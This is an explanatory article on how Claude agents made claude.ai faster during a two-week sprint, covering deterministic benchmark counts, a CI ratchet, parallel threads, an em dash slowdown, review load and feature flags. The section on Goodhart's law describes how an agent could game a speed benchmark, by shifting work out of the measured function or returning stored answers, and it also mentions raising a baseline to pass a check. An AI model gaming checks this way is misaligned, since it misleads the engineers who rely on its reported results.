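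The first of these counts was React commits per interaction. A commit is the step in which React applies changes to the page, after working out what they should be. If opening a conversation takes six commits where two would do, the program may be passing data to React in small pieces, which programmers can combine. But one commit may change a single word or draw a thousand messages. React can also re-render any number of components before a single commit, so the fix that cut sidebar re-renders by 90% may not have changed the number of commits.

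Counting function calls would reveal that kind of waste, since the React components described earlier are functions. V8 can record how often each function runs, using a feature called precise coverage that programmers mostly use to find code their tests never reach. The record might show that the app formats the date of every message again each time a new one arrives. It doesn't show how long each call takes. A call that loops through a million items counts the same as one that adds two numbers. A programmer can also lower the count by merging ten small functions into one, without removing any work.

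The browser also does work outside the app's JavaScript. Before drawing a page, it determines which style rules apply to each element (style recalculation) and then calculates each element's size and position (layout). Normally it can do this once for a whole batch of changes. But if a script changes a message's width and then immediately reads its height, the browser has to redo the layout first. A loop that does this for 100 messages can force 100 layouts instead of one. Counting layouts and style recalculations exposes this mistake, but the counts give little indication of how long each one takes. Repositioning a single button takes far less time than repositioning every message in a long conversation.

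The last count was of DOM mutations, which are changes to the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, such as adding a paragraph or changing a label. The app used to rebuild the composer between conversations, which would have caused many needless mutations. But if React re-renders a component and nothing needs to change, the count stays the same even though the main thread has been busy. Mutations also vary in how much work they cause, since widening the sidebar may move everything beside it, while correcting one letter in a title may move nothing.

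All these counts measure work, so they can't show time that the app spends waiting. For example, requesting a conversation when the user points at its title shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of instructions, commits or layouts, and may add some. Deterministic counts are useful mainly when an app is slow because the user's device is doing too much.

### Why 48% fewer instructions gave 78% less time

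According to Pogorelec, Claude cut the number of instructions on one hot path by 48%, and the time fell by 78%. That made the code 4.5 times as fast. If the remaining instructions ran at the same speed as before, the ones Claude removed had taken, on average, nearly four times as long as those that remained.

The two figures can differ for several reasons, any of which may have played a part here. One is memory access. A processor can add two numbers in less than a nanosecond, but fetching a value from main memory can take around a hundred nanoseconds, and each counts as one instruction. A change that removes slow fetches therefore reduces the time by a larger percentage than it reduces the instruction count.

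Another is garbage collection, in which V8 looks for data that the program no longer needs and frees the memory. Code that creates many temporary objects makes V8 do this more often. The search accesses memory often, so its instructions tend to be slow. It can also take longer in the real app than in a small benchmark, because V8 has more data to go through.

Compilation can affect both figures. V8 first runs a function in a slow, general form, then compiles a faster version if the program uses it often. The faster version relies on assumptions, such as that a certain value is always a number. If the program then supplies text, V8 has to return to the slower form. A small edit that keeps the types consistent can therefore remove many instructions and much of the delay. But in predictable mode, the instruction count also includes compilation that would normally happen in the background, where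 the user may not have to wait for it.

A program can also execute fewer instructions without running faster. Anthropic used to give job applicants a test in which they sped up a program on a simulated processor, and it later published the test. The score was the number of cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, that the program needed. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, matthewtejo describes getting the program down to about 25,000 cycles by having it process several items at once. Reducing the number of instructions after that barely changed the score. The simulated processor can execute several instructions in the same cycle, so removing one saves nothing if the processor still needs that cycle for the others. Processors in ordinary computers also execute instructions in parallel, although in a different way.

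A lower instruction count is a good reason to think that code has become faster, but the size of the drop is a poor estimate of the time saved. The engineers still need to time any promising version that Claude finds by counting instructions.

### Hill climbing on a count

Claude could hill climb on the count by editing the code, running the tests, and keeping the edit only if they passed and the count fell. Because the count was deterministic, one run was enough to confirm even a very small improvement. Small improvements add up. For example, twenty edits that each remove 3% of the remaining instructions remove 46% in total.

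The program in the job applicants' test starts at 147,734 cycles. Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*, a guide to the test, reports that Claude Opus 4 reached 2,164 cycles after many hours. Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 in a casual session, matching the best that any human had managed in two hours. It later reached 1,487, which trirpi, an engineer who works on similar code, describes as a 99-fold speedup. The test's code, which Mintlify reproduces, labels that result as an 11-hour run. The extra hours still helped, but they saved hundreds of cycles rather than tens of thousands.

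Hill climbing needs more than a speed score, because a program can always become faster by leaving out part of its job. Before measuring speed, the same test therefore checks the program's answers on eight different sets of random data. If any answer is wrong, the score becomes 295,468 cycles, twice the starting figure.

Other companies have used the method on real software. Willison reports that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, had an agent run experiments on Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages from templates. A script ran the tests and gave the agent the benchmark scores. Liquid became 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations, another measure that counts work instead of time.

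Hill climbing keeps only changes that improve speed, so it can miss a better design if reaching it takes several edits that each make the code slower at first. An agent can avoid this by trying larger changes as a whole, as the engineers encouraged Claude to do when they asked for "wacky ideas."

### A check that kept the gains

After Claude sped up the hot path, a check in continuous integration rejected any change that raised the instruction count. Programmers call this a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

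The check was useful because many people and Claude sessions were editing the app at once. Nobody would notice a change that made the app 1% slower, but 70 such changes would make it take twice as long. A check based on timing would often have missed them. It would also have rejected harmless changes at random, and programmers who see that happen a lot tend to rerun the check until it passes.

A ratchet can also block useful changes, since some of them need more instructions. If the hot path has to handle a new kind of message, for example, someone must decide whether the feature is worth the extra work and, if so, raise the baseline. Storing the baseline alongside the code makes the new number appear in the pull request, where a reviewer can object if Claude has raised it just to get a change through. The check covers only code that has a benchmark, so the app can still become slower elsewhere.

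### When the count improves and the app does not

An agent asked to lower a number may do so without helping anyone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Even without cheating, Claude might move a calculation out of the function that the benchmark covers and into one that it doesn't, and the user would wait just as long. It might reduce the number of instructions by keeping much more data in memory, which could slow down an old laptop. Or it might tune the code to the benchmark's example, such as a 20-message conversation, and make a 2,000-message one slower. An agent can also cheat outright, for instance by recognising the benchmark and returning a stored answer. By December 2026, researchers had measured how often agents game speed tests.

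People make a similar mistake when they celebrate a faster component without checking whether customers wait less. Speedshop, a consultancy, described this pattern in a report on a product called Fin. Someone would announce that they had made their part 80% faster, and colleagues would cheer on Slack, but the company couldn't tell whether the improvement had affected anyone. Speedshop recommended measuring everything against one large benchmark that reflects what customers experience, instead of using scattered small ones.

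Anthropic's engineers kept the small benchmarks but compared them with users' waiting times. According to *Speed as an engineering discipline, not a vibe* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on the sprint, they kept only the counts that tracked those times and were willing to throw out the rest. Although claudenews praises this approach, it asks how often the counts had been misleading, and warns that the comparison is hard to do reliably and that another team should expect many false starts.

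The engineers were merging many changes at once, so if Claude halved the number of layouts and the app became faster that week, some other change could have been responsible. A feature flag generally allows a better comparison, because engineers can turn the new code on for a random half of users and compare their waiting times with everyone else's over the same days. Each timing is still noisy, but a popular app produces enough of them to average out much of the noise.

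A count that tracks waiting times at first may also stop tracking them. In ordinary development, DOM mutations and waiting times may fall together because the app is doing less. An agent trying specifically to reduce mutations may find ways to avoid them that save no time. Engineers therefore have to keep checking the count against field measurements for as long as an agent is targeting it.

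## How Claude found and fixed faults in parallel Slack threads

Deterministic counts let Claude test a fix in a single run, but it still had to find the slow code, get the fix to users and check that it worked for them. It repeated these steps in separate Slack threads for different lines of work. The table, based on Wang and colleagues' account, shows who did what.

| Step | Claude | Engineers |
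|---|---|---|
| Find a slow spot | Studied usage data and the code | Set goals and picked the first projects |
| Build a measure | Wrote the benchmark | Sometimes suggested what to count |
| Try a fix | Edited the code and measured again, for hours if necessary | Decided on trade-offs |
| Open a pull request | Proposed the change | Approved it before it was merged |
| Watch the deploy and report back | Looked for slowdowns and posted results in the thread | Chose what to pursue next |

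Either side could start the cycle, and Claude could go through most of the steps alone.

One fix shows how the first half of the cycle worked. A conversation in claude.ai is a tree rather than a list, because a user can edit an earlier message and start a new branch. To display a conversation, the app first runs a routine that assembles this tree from the stored messages. According to Blanco (2026), in *Claude AI más rápido*, Claude used Valgrind to see where the routine's instructions went. A quarter went to looking up messages by ID, and the routine looked up the same ID three times.

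These lookups were also of a slow kind called megamorphic. When a line of JavaScript reads a property from an object, V8 saves the property's location so that it can go straight there next time. This works if the line keeps reading the same property from similar objects. If the line handles too many different kinds of objects or properties, V8 stops saving a location for each and uses a slower, general search.

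Within an hour, Claude had cut the routine's instructions by 48%. This routine was the hot path whose running time fell by 78%. Claude must have found savings beyond the repeated lookups, because looking up each ID once instead of three times would remove about 17% of the instructions, and removing every lookup would save only 25%. In the same hour, Claude cut instructions by 31% in a part of Claude Code that scans status lines, which reduced its running time by 44%. Blanco's figures for the message routine match Pogorelec's, although Blanco wrongly calls Claude Tag a model.

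### From one question to more than 150 threads

The work could branch quickly. When Attard asked about replacing wall-clock timing, Claude suggested five counts and asked, "Which do you want first?" Within 15 minutes of the original question, Attard had told it to explore all five in parallel and "ping me in all of them".

Suppose there are five investigations, and each takes Claude an hour and Attard five minutes. Claude would need five hours to do them one after another, but only one hour to do them in parallel. Attard would spend 25 minutes either way. Parallel threads therefore reduce waiting time but not the human attention required, which is more likely to become the limit as threads are added.

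The whole channel grew in the same way, as Claude added its own proposals to the original projects. Pogorelec reports that at one point more than 150 threads were running at once.

Most threads must have run for long stretches with nobody watching, because an engineer who spent three minutes a day on each of 150 threads would need seven and a half hours. Claude also can't have been writing new code in every thread all the time, since 200 merged changes a day would average one per thread about every 18 hours. It presumably spent the rest of the time on profiling, building benchmarks, failed attempts, waiting for approval and watching deploys.

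The engineers steered Claude mainly by setting goals and making trade-offs. *Claude.ai 3 veces más rápido* (Blanco, 2026) gives the example of deciding how much code complexity to accept for how many milliseconds saved. Claude could measure the milliseconds, but a speed benchmark doesn't measure how much harder the code will be to change a year later. A model that optimizes only for speed would accept almost any complication that saves time, so someone has to decide when a speedup is too small to justify the added complexity.

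Several engineers could steer the same thread, which a summary of a conference session by AI Engineer (2026) describes as a shift from individual sessions to team conversations. Engineers can share the work more easily this way, but they can also give the thread conflicting instructions.

Parallel threads can also interfere with each other. If fixes from two threads change the same lines, Claude or an engineer has to reconcile them before merging the second. Two fixes may also remove the same delay in different ways, so one of them adds code without saving any time. The channel's shared notes help Claude avoid this, but only if they are up to date.

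### How an em dash froze the page

Claude's replies often contain computer code. The app displays each piece of code in a separate block and uses syntax highlighting, which colours keywords, quoted text and comments differently to make the code easier to read. Pogorelec reports that highlighting a finished code block could freeze the page for about a second. Em dashes, the long dashes common in Claude's prose, caused the freeze.

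V8 stores a string, or piece of text, in one of two ways. The compact way uses one byte per character. A byte has 256 possible values, one for each character in Latin-1, which covers English and most Western European languages. If a string contains even one character outside Latin-1, V8 stores the whole string as UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters and four for some, such as most emoji.

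The table compares two strings that differ only in their middle character. The first contains a hyphen and the second an em dash.

| String | Character numbers | Bytes in memory |
|---|---|---|
| a-b | 97, 45, 98 | 97, 45, 98 |
| a—b | 97, 8212, 98 | 97, 0, 20, 32, 98, 0 |

The em dash is number 8212, which is too large for one byte. V8 stores it as the two bytes 20 and 32, since 32 × 256 + 20 = 8212. The letters would still fit in one byte each, but V8 now gives each one a second byte containing zero.

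The extra memory does little harm by itself. A reply of 20,000 characters grows from about 20 kilobytes to 40, which is tiny for a modern computer. The freeze came from the highlighter's regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe text. A regex for a whole number might describe "one or more digits in a row". Highlighters have many such patterns for each programming language and try them repeatedly as they move through the code.

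V8 compiles a regex separately for one-byte and two-byte strings. The one-byte version handles only 256 characters, so V8 can leave out any part of the pattern that only other characters could match, while the two-byte version has to keep those parts. The extra time per match attempt is too small to notice, but a highlighter can make a very large number of attempts. If it made 500,000 on a long code block and each took two microseconds longer, the user would wait an extra second. The matching runs on the main thread, so the user can't type or click until it finishes.

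An em dash in the first sentence of a reply could slow down the highlighting of a code block many paragraphs below, even if the code contained no em dash. V8 stored the whole reply in two-byte form. When a program cuts a long section out of a string, V8 usually saves time by referring to that section of the original instead of copying its characters, so the code block stayed in two-byte form too.

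This would have made the fault hard to track down. The same code could appear instantly in one reply and freeze the page in another, depending on the punctuation in the surrounding text. Curly quotation marks also caused the problem. A programmer who tested the highlighter on code alone, or on sample text with plain hyphens and straight quotation marks, would never have seen it. Users who talk to Claude in Russian, Chinese or Japanese were probably on the slower path nearly all the time, because those languages use scripts outside Latin-1.

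A twenty-line change fixed it. One possible fix of that size is to copy the code into a new string before highlighting it, so that V8 can store the copy in one-byte form. Copying goes through the text only once, which is much faster than trying dozens of patterns at each position.

Such a copy doesn't help if the code contains a curly quotation mark or a comment in Chinese. A programmer can then replace each character outside Latin-1 with a Latin-1 stand-in, run the patterns and put the originals back. This works because the highlighter mainly needs the positions where each keyword or comment begins and ends. But it is riskier, because a pattern may treat the stand-in differently from the original and colour the code wrongly.

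Training Claude to use fewer em dashes would have been a poor alternative. It would have made the freeze rarer in English, but it wouldn't have helped people who write in other scripts, and any emoji or curly quotation mark would still have triggered the freeze.

### A lag that the measurements missed

The highlighting freeze could occur outside all four user journeys because it came when Claude finished a reply, not when the user sent a message or opened a conversation. Blanco mentions that Claude also found half a million unnoticed reloads a day. If a timer treats each reload as a new page load, it may record two loads of normal length where the user experienced one long wait, and the 75th percentile load time would look fine.

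In another case, a person found a lag in the sidebar that the measurements had missed. A screen recording showed the lag. The thirteen timers covered only the four user journeys, so other sidebar actions, such as scrolling through old titles or opening a menu to rename one, could be slow without changing any of the thirteen figures.

With a recording, nobody needs to decide beforehand what to time. It can also provide a rough measurement. If 30 frames of a 60-frame-per-second video pass between a click and the response, the lag is half a second. But a recording covers only one person's computer, and someone has to notice the problem and think it worth reporting.

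Meta had a similar experience with Threads, its social network. Meta's *How did the Threads iOS team maintain the app's performance* (2024) describes a metric called %FIRE, the percentage of people who have a frustrating experience with images loading. In 2024 a bug made users' profile photos flicker. The app reuses parts of the screen as people scroll, and it wrongly compared the data behind the old and new contents. The flickering annoyed users but did not affect %FIRE, which was not designed to count it.

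Wang and colleagues begin their account with the line "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster". The sidebar lag shows the weakness of relying on measurement. A model that works to lower a set of numbers has little reason to examine parts of the app that don't affect them. As those numbers improve, the remaining annoyances are more likely to be ones that nobody has measured. Claude's standing instructions were to judge whether the existing measurements were complete, which partly addressed this because it could look for gaps such as buttons without timers. But it is harder to notice from code and dashboards that something feels slow or looks wrong.

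Engineers can reduce the problem with broader measurements. Google's Interaction to Next Paint, for example, times every click, tap and key press on a page, so it would detect a sidebar menu that opens late. But it doesn't measure scrolling or hovering, so a list that stutters as the user scrolls could still get a perfect score. Complaints, recordings and the staff's own use of the app remain useful because people notice problems that no one planned to measure.

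### The 8-millisecond budget

Smooth scrolling and typing depend on how quickly the app can update the still pictures, or frames, that a screen shows in sequence. Many screens show 60 frames a second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds, and faster screens show 120, or one every 8.3 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues discuss "an 8-millisecond budget", which is close to the time per frame on the faster screens and so is most likely a limit on how long the app may work on each frame.

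Frame budgets are common in games, and Anthropic's Claude Code team already used one for the version of its product that runs in a terminal (a text-only window). In January, Willison (2026) quoted team member Chris Lloyd, who compared the program to "a small game engine". For every frame, it uses React to work out what to display, arranges the elements, draws them on a grid, compares the result with the previous screen and sends the terminal only the differences. Lloyd put the budget at about 16 milliseconds per frame, twice as long as a budget of 8 milliseconds, and said roughly 5 of the 16 were available for everything after React's part.

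Missing the deadline by a little can be as bad as missing it by a lot. A screen with 120 frames a second shows a frame every 8.3 milliseconds. If the app needs 9 milliseconds, the screen repeats the old picture, and the user sees the update only after 16.7 milliseconds. Cutting the work from 16 milliseconds to 9 would therefore make no visible difference, but cutting it from 9 to 8 would double the frame rate. In a page load, by contrast, every millisecond saved shortens the wait.

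The 75th percentile is also a poor guide here, because if three quarters of frames met the budget, up to 30 could still be late every second, and movement would look jerky. A frame budget has to hold nearly all the time, including on old computers. Work that takes 6 milliseconds on a developer's laptop takes 12 on one that is half as fast. The browser also uses part of each frame for its own work, so the app's JavaScript has to finish in even less time.

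Several of the sprint's fixes make such a budget easier to meet. Cutting the sidebar's re-renders leaves more time in each frame for what the user is doing, and keeping the composer on the page avoids a burst of work when the user switches conversations. The em dash fix removed a much longer interruption, since a one-second freeze misses about 120 frames on a fast screen.

When programmers can't make a job short enough, they can divide it. Suppose highlighting a very long code block takes one second. The app could do it in 200 pieces of 5 milliseconds and let the browser draw a frame after each one. At 120 frames a second, the highlighting would take about 1.7 seconds instead of one, but the user could keep typing and scrolling in the meantime. A benchmark that timed only the highlighting would show this improvement as a slowdown.

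Another common technique is to draw only what is visible. If a sidebar holds 500 conversations but has room for 20, the app can create about 20 rows and change their contents as the user scrolls. This greatly reduces the work per frame. However, the browser's own search can't find titles the app hasn't drawn, and fast scrolling may briefly show blank space.

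## Merging more than 3,000 changes without a rollback

The engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in 14 days into an app that people were using at the time. That is about 214 a day. If they approved changes only on working days, it is 300 a day, or one every 96 seconds of an eight-hour day. Gigazine, a Japanese news site, reported more than 200 changes on the busiest day, but that figure makes more sense as a daily average. With an average of 214, a peak in the low 200s would mean that the engineers merged almost as many changes on weekends as on weekdays.

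Each change had to pass automated tests, an automated review and an engineer's review before it was merged. After that, feature flags, a trial among employees and monitoring limited the harm from any remaining faults.

### Tests on a moving codebase

Speed fixes suit automated tests because a good fix doesn't change how the app behaves. Programmers can check it with the tests they already have, whereas a new feature needs new ones. During the sprint, continuous integration also rejected changes that raised the instruction count on a hot path.

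But tests find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to look for. For example, if the composer carries a half-written message into the next conversation, a test can catch this only by typing a few words, switching conversations and checking whether the words are still there. A test that checks only whether the composer appears would miss the fault.

Merging this quickly also means that the tests check a version of the app that is out of date by the time they finish. With a merge every 96 seconds, about a dozen other changes join the shared code if the tests take 20 minutes. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together, for instance if one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name.

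Many companies handle this with a merge queue, which tests each change together with the ones ahead of it. A queue that tested changes one at a time would process only 24 in an eight-hour day, so it has to test them in batches or start several tests at once, assuming the earlier changes will pass. If one of those changes fails, the queue has to repeat the tests for the changes behind it.

### Claude as a reviewer

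The automated reviewer is also Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that looks for bugs in each pull request, and reports that the company runs it on nearly all of its own. After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Human reviewers had evidently been letting many changes through with little comment. Customers had told Anthropic that their developers, too, often skimmed pull requests. A substantive comment can still be mistaken, so the 54% doesn't measure how many changes had real bugs.

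A better test is whether the reviewer would have prevented past failures. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. This is impressive because all of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time.

The share may have been different in the sprint. Anthropic credits the code in its retrospective analysis to its engineers, so Claude was mostly looking for other people's mistakes. In the sprint Claude also wrote the fixes, and a reviewer built on a similar model may share the author's blind spots. A retrospective analysis also starts from known bugs, whereas an engineer working on a live change has to judge whether a warning is correct, and may dismiss a correct one if recent warnings were false.

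A hypothetical example shows how much the other safeguards still have to catch. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 changes contained a serious bug that the tests missed. The reviewer would catch ten of those 30 bugs. For even a 50% chance of a sprint without incidents, the later safeguards would need about a 97% chance of stopping each of the remaining 20.

In October, Anthropic gave a fuller account of code review on its Claude Code team. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of that product's code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An automated reviewer has the advantage that it can reread a change fifty times, which no human colleague would do. But so many rounds may also be a sign of trouble, because each correction is new code that can have faults of its own.

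Anthropic's account also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. That can uncover old bugs, but it can also delay an unrelated change. In a sprint with 300 changes per working day, someone has to decide which of these findings can wait.

### What an engineer can check in a few minutes

Wang and colleagues write that the engineers approved every change, but they don't say there how many engineers there were, so the load on each person depends on the assumed team size. The table uses 300 changes per working day and three possible team sizes, the smallest of which is three, the number of people who signed the account.

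| Engineers approving changes | Changes per engineer per day | Minutes per change, reviewing for eight hours | Minutes per change, reviewing for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 16 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 48 | 12 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, since the engineers also set goals, weighed trade-offs and answered Claude in as many as 150 threads. Unless the team was large, they spent a few minutes on a typical change.

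A few minutes can be enough for an engineer to read all of a small change like the twenty-line fix for em dashes, compare it with its description and look at the benchmark result. That isn't enough time to work out how a change to the composer will behave in three products, on the website and on the desktop. Even a careful reader can miss faults that depend on a rare sequence of events, such as the bug in March that made Claude Code forgetful after an idle hour.

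At this speed, an engineer is better placed to judge whether a change is a good idea than whether every line is correct. If Claude proposes 500 extra lines to save two milliseconds, an engineer can reject the change in seconds. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* recommends this division of labour to customers. Every pull request gets the same automated checks, which rank their findings by severity. People then consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

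While the sprint was under way, Anthropic was encouraging other companies to rethink their approval rules. Its guide to software development, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, published on 21 August, argues that many teams have kept the approval steps and reviews they had before AI wrote their code, and that these stall the gains from AI. The sprint's engineers still had a person approve every change, though the approval must have been quick. This was in line with company practice as described in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. In it, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says that Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of its code, while engineers are responsible for the final approval.

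To judge a risk, the engineer needs to know roughly how the affected part of the app works. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code. (Its headline makes the stronger claim that nobody needs one.) This is normal for a large product, but in the past someone usually understood each part because they had written it. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, an engineer with a question about some code now asks Claude first, instead of looking for the author. This saves time when Claude is right, but if Claude misunderstood something when it wrote the code, it may repeat the mistake when it explains the code to the person approving it. The team has also acknowledged that it still lacks one of the controls for its review process.

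Practitioners elsewhere put less weight on whether a person has read every line and more on how much harm a mistake could do. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius". *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, by Honeycomb, a company that makes software-monitoring tools, adds that engineers should be more cautious the closer their code is to stored data. AI Engineer reports that the Claude Code team similarly requires designated owners to approve any change to critical areas, such as the system prompt (the standing text that tells the model how to behave). In other areas, automated review has to prove reliable in each one before the team depends on it there.

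By this standard, much of the sprint's work was fairly safe. If a sidebar displays incorrectly, the user can reload the page and nothing is lost. A fault in loading or sending messages is more serious, since it could show someone an incomplete conversation or send a draft to the wrong one. The 3,000 changes therefore didn't all need the same amount of checking.

### Nearly 200 feature flags

The engineers put risky changes behind short-lived feature flags. They added nearly 200 flags in two weeks and had removed more than half by the end, Pogorelec reports. Most of the changes must have gone out without a flag, since even at an average of three changes per flag, the flags would have covered only about a fifth of the 3,000.

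Flags don't suit every fix in the sprint. The static composer appears before the app's code starts running, so the code can't check a flag first. The desktop app's code cache helps at the start of a launch, when the app may not yet have fetched the flag settings from Anthropic's servers.

Once a change is known to work, its flag becomes a burden because the program still contains both the old code and the new, and anyone who edits that part of the app has to keep both working. A programmer or Claude may also spend an hour improving the old version without noticing that no user has run it for weeks.

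Flags also multiply the number of possible versions of the app. One flag gives two versions, and ten independent flags give 1,024. A hundred, roughly the most that can have been left at the end of the sprint, give more than a million trillion trillion. No team can test them all. Most combinations behave as expected because the flags control unrelated things, but two changes that work separately may fail when both are on.

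Leftover flags also slow the app directly. Browsers have to download and compile the old code along with the new, and the app has to look up the flags before it can run either version. If it waits for the server to send them, each launch requires an extra network round trip.

Removing a flag takes another change, which needs its own review and carries the risk that a programmer deletes the wrong branch. It also removes the quick way to undo the change the flag controls. Engineers therefore have a reason to wait, and users won't notice the clean-up. Claude makes it less work because it can list old flags and propose their removal. More than half of the flags were gone within two weeks, so the engineers were treating removal as part of the sprint.

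### Employees first, then everyone

The riskiest changes went to Anthropic's employees first. The company already worked this way. Willison notes that the Claude Code team gives new features to employees first, then releases only those that employees keep using. Testing a speed fix is simpler because employees only need to find out whether anything has broken.

A trial like this is more likely to find a fault when more people take part. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, the chance that at least one participant runs into it is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. Someone still has to notice the fault and report it.

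Employees report faults well because they know whom to tell and can describe what happened. But they probably have newer laptops and better connections than most customers, and a larger share of them use the app in English. A fault like the highlighting freeze, which was probably most common in non-Latin scripts, could therefore seem rarer inside the company than outside it.

### Watching each deploy

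After each deploy, Claude checked whether the app had become slower. A sudden slowdown in a common action, such as opening a conversation, can appear within minutes. Small slowdowns take longer to distinguish from ordinary variation. Desktop users install updates at different times, so a new fault spreads gradually.

When Claude saw a problem, it still had to work out which change had caused it, which is harder when more changes go out together. For comparison, Honeycomb releases new code about once an hour, or 12 to 14 times a day, according to Fong Jones's (2026) conference talk *30 to 70 PRs a day*. On a day with about 70 changes, each deploy contains five or six.

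On the same schedule, the sprint's 300 changes per working day would mean about 23 in each deploy. To find the change that caused a fault, engineers can test a version with half of the changes, see whether the fault appears, and repeat with the half that must contain it. This takes at most five tests for 23 changes. It works badly if the fault appears only now and then, or if only two changes together cause it.

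Frequent deploys also limit how long a fault lasts. At Honeycomb the next release is never much more than an hour away, so engineers can usually recover within an hour by deploying a fix. The company now plans to replace the hourly schedule with a separate observation period for each change, which would make each change's effects easier to see.

### What the statement covers

Wang and colleagues write that they merged the changes "without a single customer-facing incident or rollback". This doesn't rule out every fault. A fault that employees found before the change reached the public would not be customer-facing. Companies also usually reserve "incident" for faults serious enough to need an organised response, so a menu that opens in the wrong place for an afternoon may annoy thousands of people without counting as one.

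Engineers can undo a change without a rollback by turning off its flag, which is one reason Honeycomb recommends flags. The lack of rollbacks is therefore partly due to how the engineers released the changes, and it doesn't mean that every change worked the first time.

Engineers can also revert a change by merging a new one that removes it. Fong Jones says Honeycomb has one to three reverts or reworked changes on a day with about 70 merges. At that rate, 3,000 changes would result in 43 to 129 of them. Each revert would go out with a normal release and count as a merged change, so the sprint could have had dozens of reverts without a rollback.

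Even so, a sprint without incidents is unusual at this volume. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024 and 53 in the second quarter of 2026, after AI helped raise its output of changes to about 2.5 times the earlier level. Its daily averages imply that it merged roughly 2,700 changes on weekdays over that quarter, or about 50 changes per incident. At that rate, the sprint would have had about 60 incidents.

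The comparison is rough because Honeycomb may count faults that no customer noticed, some incidents have nothing to do with new code, and its engineers were building features as well as speeding up existing ones. But a difference of 60 to zero is too large to attribute to luck. If each change independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a customer-facing incident, the chance of no incidents in 3,000 changes would have been 5%.

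Some faults can also take weeks to trace. The changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring harmed users for weeks before Anthropic recognised the cause. Wang and colleagues published their account 27 days after the sprint ended, long enough for most serious faults to be noticed, but perhaps not a subtle one that affects few people.

### Incidents on the public status page

Claude's users did have several incidents between 13 and 27 August. Anthropic's public status page (2026) lists a problem with the API, Claude Code and Cowork that lasted from 20:14 to 20:38 UTC on 14 August. Requests to the model Claude Fable 5 also produced errors that evening, and Pulsetic's *Incident #6442* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted just over four hours in total.

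IsDown's *Elevated errors on requests to multiple models* (2026) reports that errors affected several models for 28 minutes on 20 August, in the API and on claude.ai. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records errors on 24 August that lasted almost three hours. These errors affected the models' answers rather than the app itself.

Three other incidents kept people out of the app. The worst was on 16 August, when users could not log in to claude.ai, Claude Code or Cowork for about 36 minutes, according to IsDown's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026). Pulsetic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) classes the outage as critical and counts up to 329 user reports an hour. The API failed at the same time, which a change to the claude.ai interface would be unlikely to cause, so the fault was probably in a system that all of these products share.

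The other two, both on Monday 24 August, are harder to separate from the sprint. Users could not log in to claude.ai from 9:02 to 9:08 a.m. California time. IsDown's *Errors logging into Claude.ai* (2026) mentions a possible further problem with the desktop app, which Anthropic was still investigating when it closed the incident. IsDown's *Issues logging into Claude.ai* (2026) reports that access to claude.ai failed again from 1:00 to 1:08 p.m. Both failures also affected people who log in to Claude Code with a subscription.

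A six-minute failure delays someone trying to open claude.ai by as much time as the sprint saved on about 140 fresh page loads. Pogorelec takes Wang and colleagues' statement to mean that none of the sprint's changes caused an incident. These incidents don't contradict that if they had another cause, but IsDown's entries for 24 August don't give one. A separate fault is more likely than one introduced by the sprint, because login depends largely on Anthropic's servers, while the sprint's best-documented fixes were to the program on the user's device.

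## The before-and-after figures of 27 August

By 27 August, the last day of the sprint, all thirteen waits were shorter. The table gives the 75th percentile on each date in milliseconds, as reported by Wang and colleagues. The ratio is the old time divided by the new one, so a ratio of 2 means the wait halved.

| Journey | Product | Platform | 13 August | 27 August | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
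| Launching the app | Whole app | Website | 3,085 | 550 | 5.6 |
| Launching the app | Whole app | Desktop | 6,310 | 3,328 | 1.9 |
| Starting a conversation | Chat | Website | 416 | 273 | 1.5 |
| Starting a conversation | Chat | Desktop | 460 | 224 | 2.1 |
| Starting a conversation | Claude Code | Desktop | 837 | 347 | 2.4 |
| Loading a conversation | Chat | Website | 1,557 | 646 | 2.4 |
| Loading a conversation | Chat | Desktop | 1,353 | 488 | 2.8 |
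| Loading a conversation | Cowork (cloud) | Desktop | 2,566 | 728 | 3.5 |
| Loading a conversation | Claude Code | Desktop | 545 | 262 | 2.1 |
| Sending a message | Chat | Website | 180 | 59 | 3.1 |
| Sending a message | Chat | Desktop | 140 | 64 | 2.2 |
| Sending a message | Cowork (cloud) | Desktop | 928 | 48 | 19 |
| Sending a message | Claude Code | Desktop | 250 | 52 | 4.8 |

A high ratio doesn't always mean a large time saving. The desktop launch has the second-lowest ratio, but it became 3 seconds shorter, the largest reduction of any wait. Sending a message in Cowork became 19 times as fast, which saved 0.88 seconds.

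Many of the savings are large enough to notice. On 13 August, all four times for sending a message were above 0.1 seconds, roughly the longest delay that still feels instantaneous. Two weeks later, all four were below it. The number of waits longer than a second fell from five of the thirteen to one, the desktop launch.

Percentages can make the gains look more alike than they are. Qureshi (2026), in *How Anthropic Made Claude.ai 3x Faster in 14 Days*, calls the change in the fresh load an "82% speed improvement". The load takes 82% less time, which makes it 5.6 times as fast, while sending a message in Cowork takes 95% less time and is about 20 times as fast.

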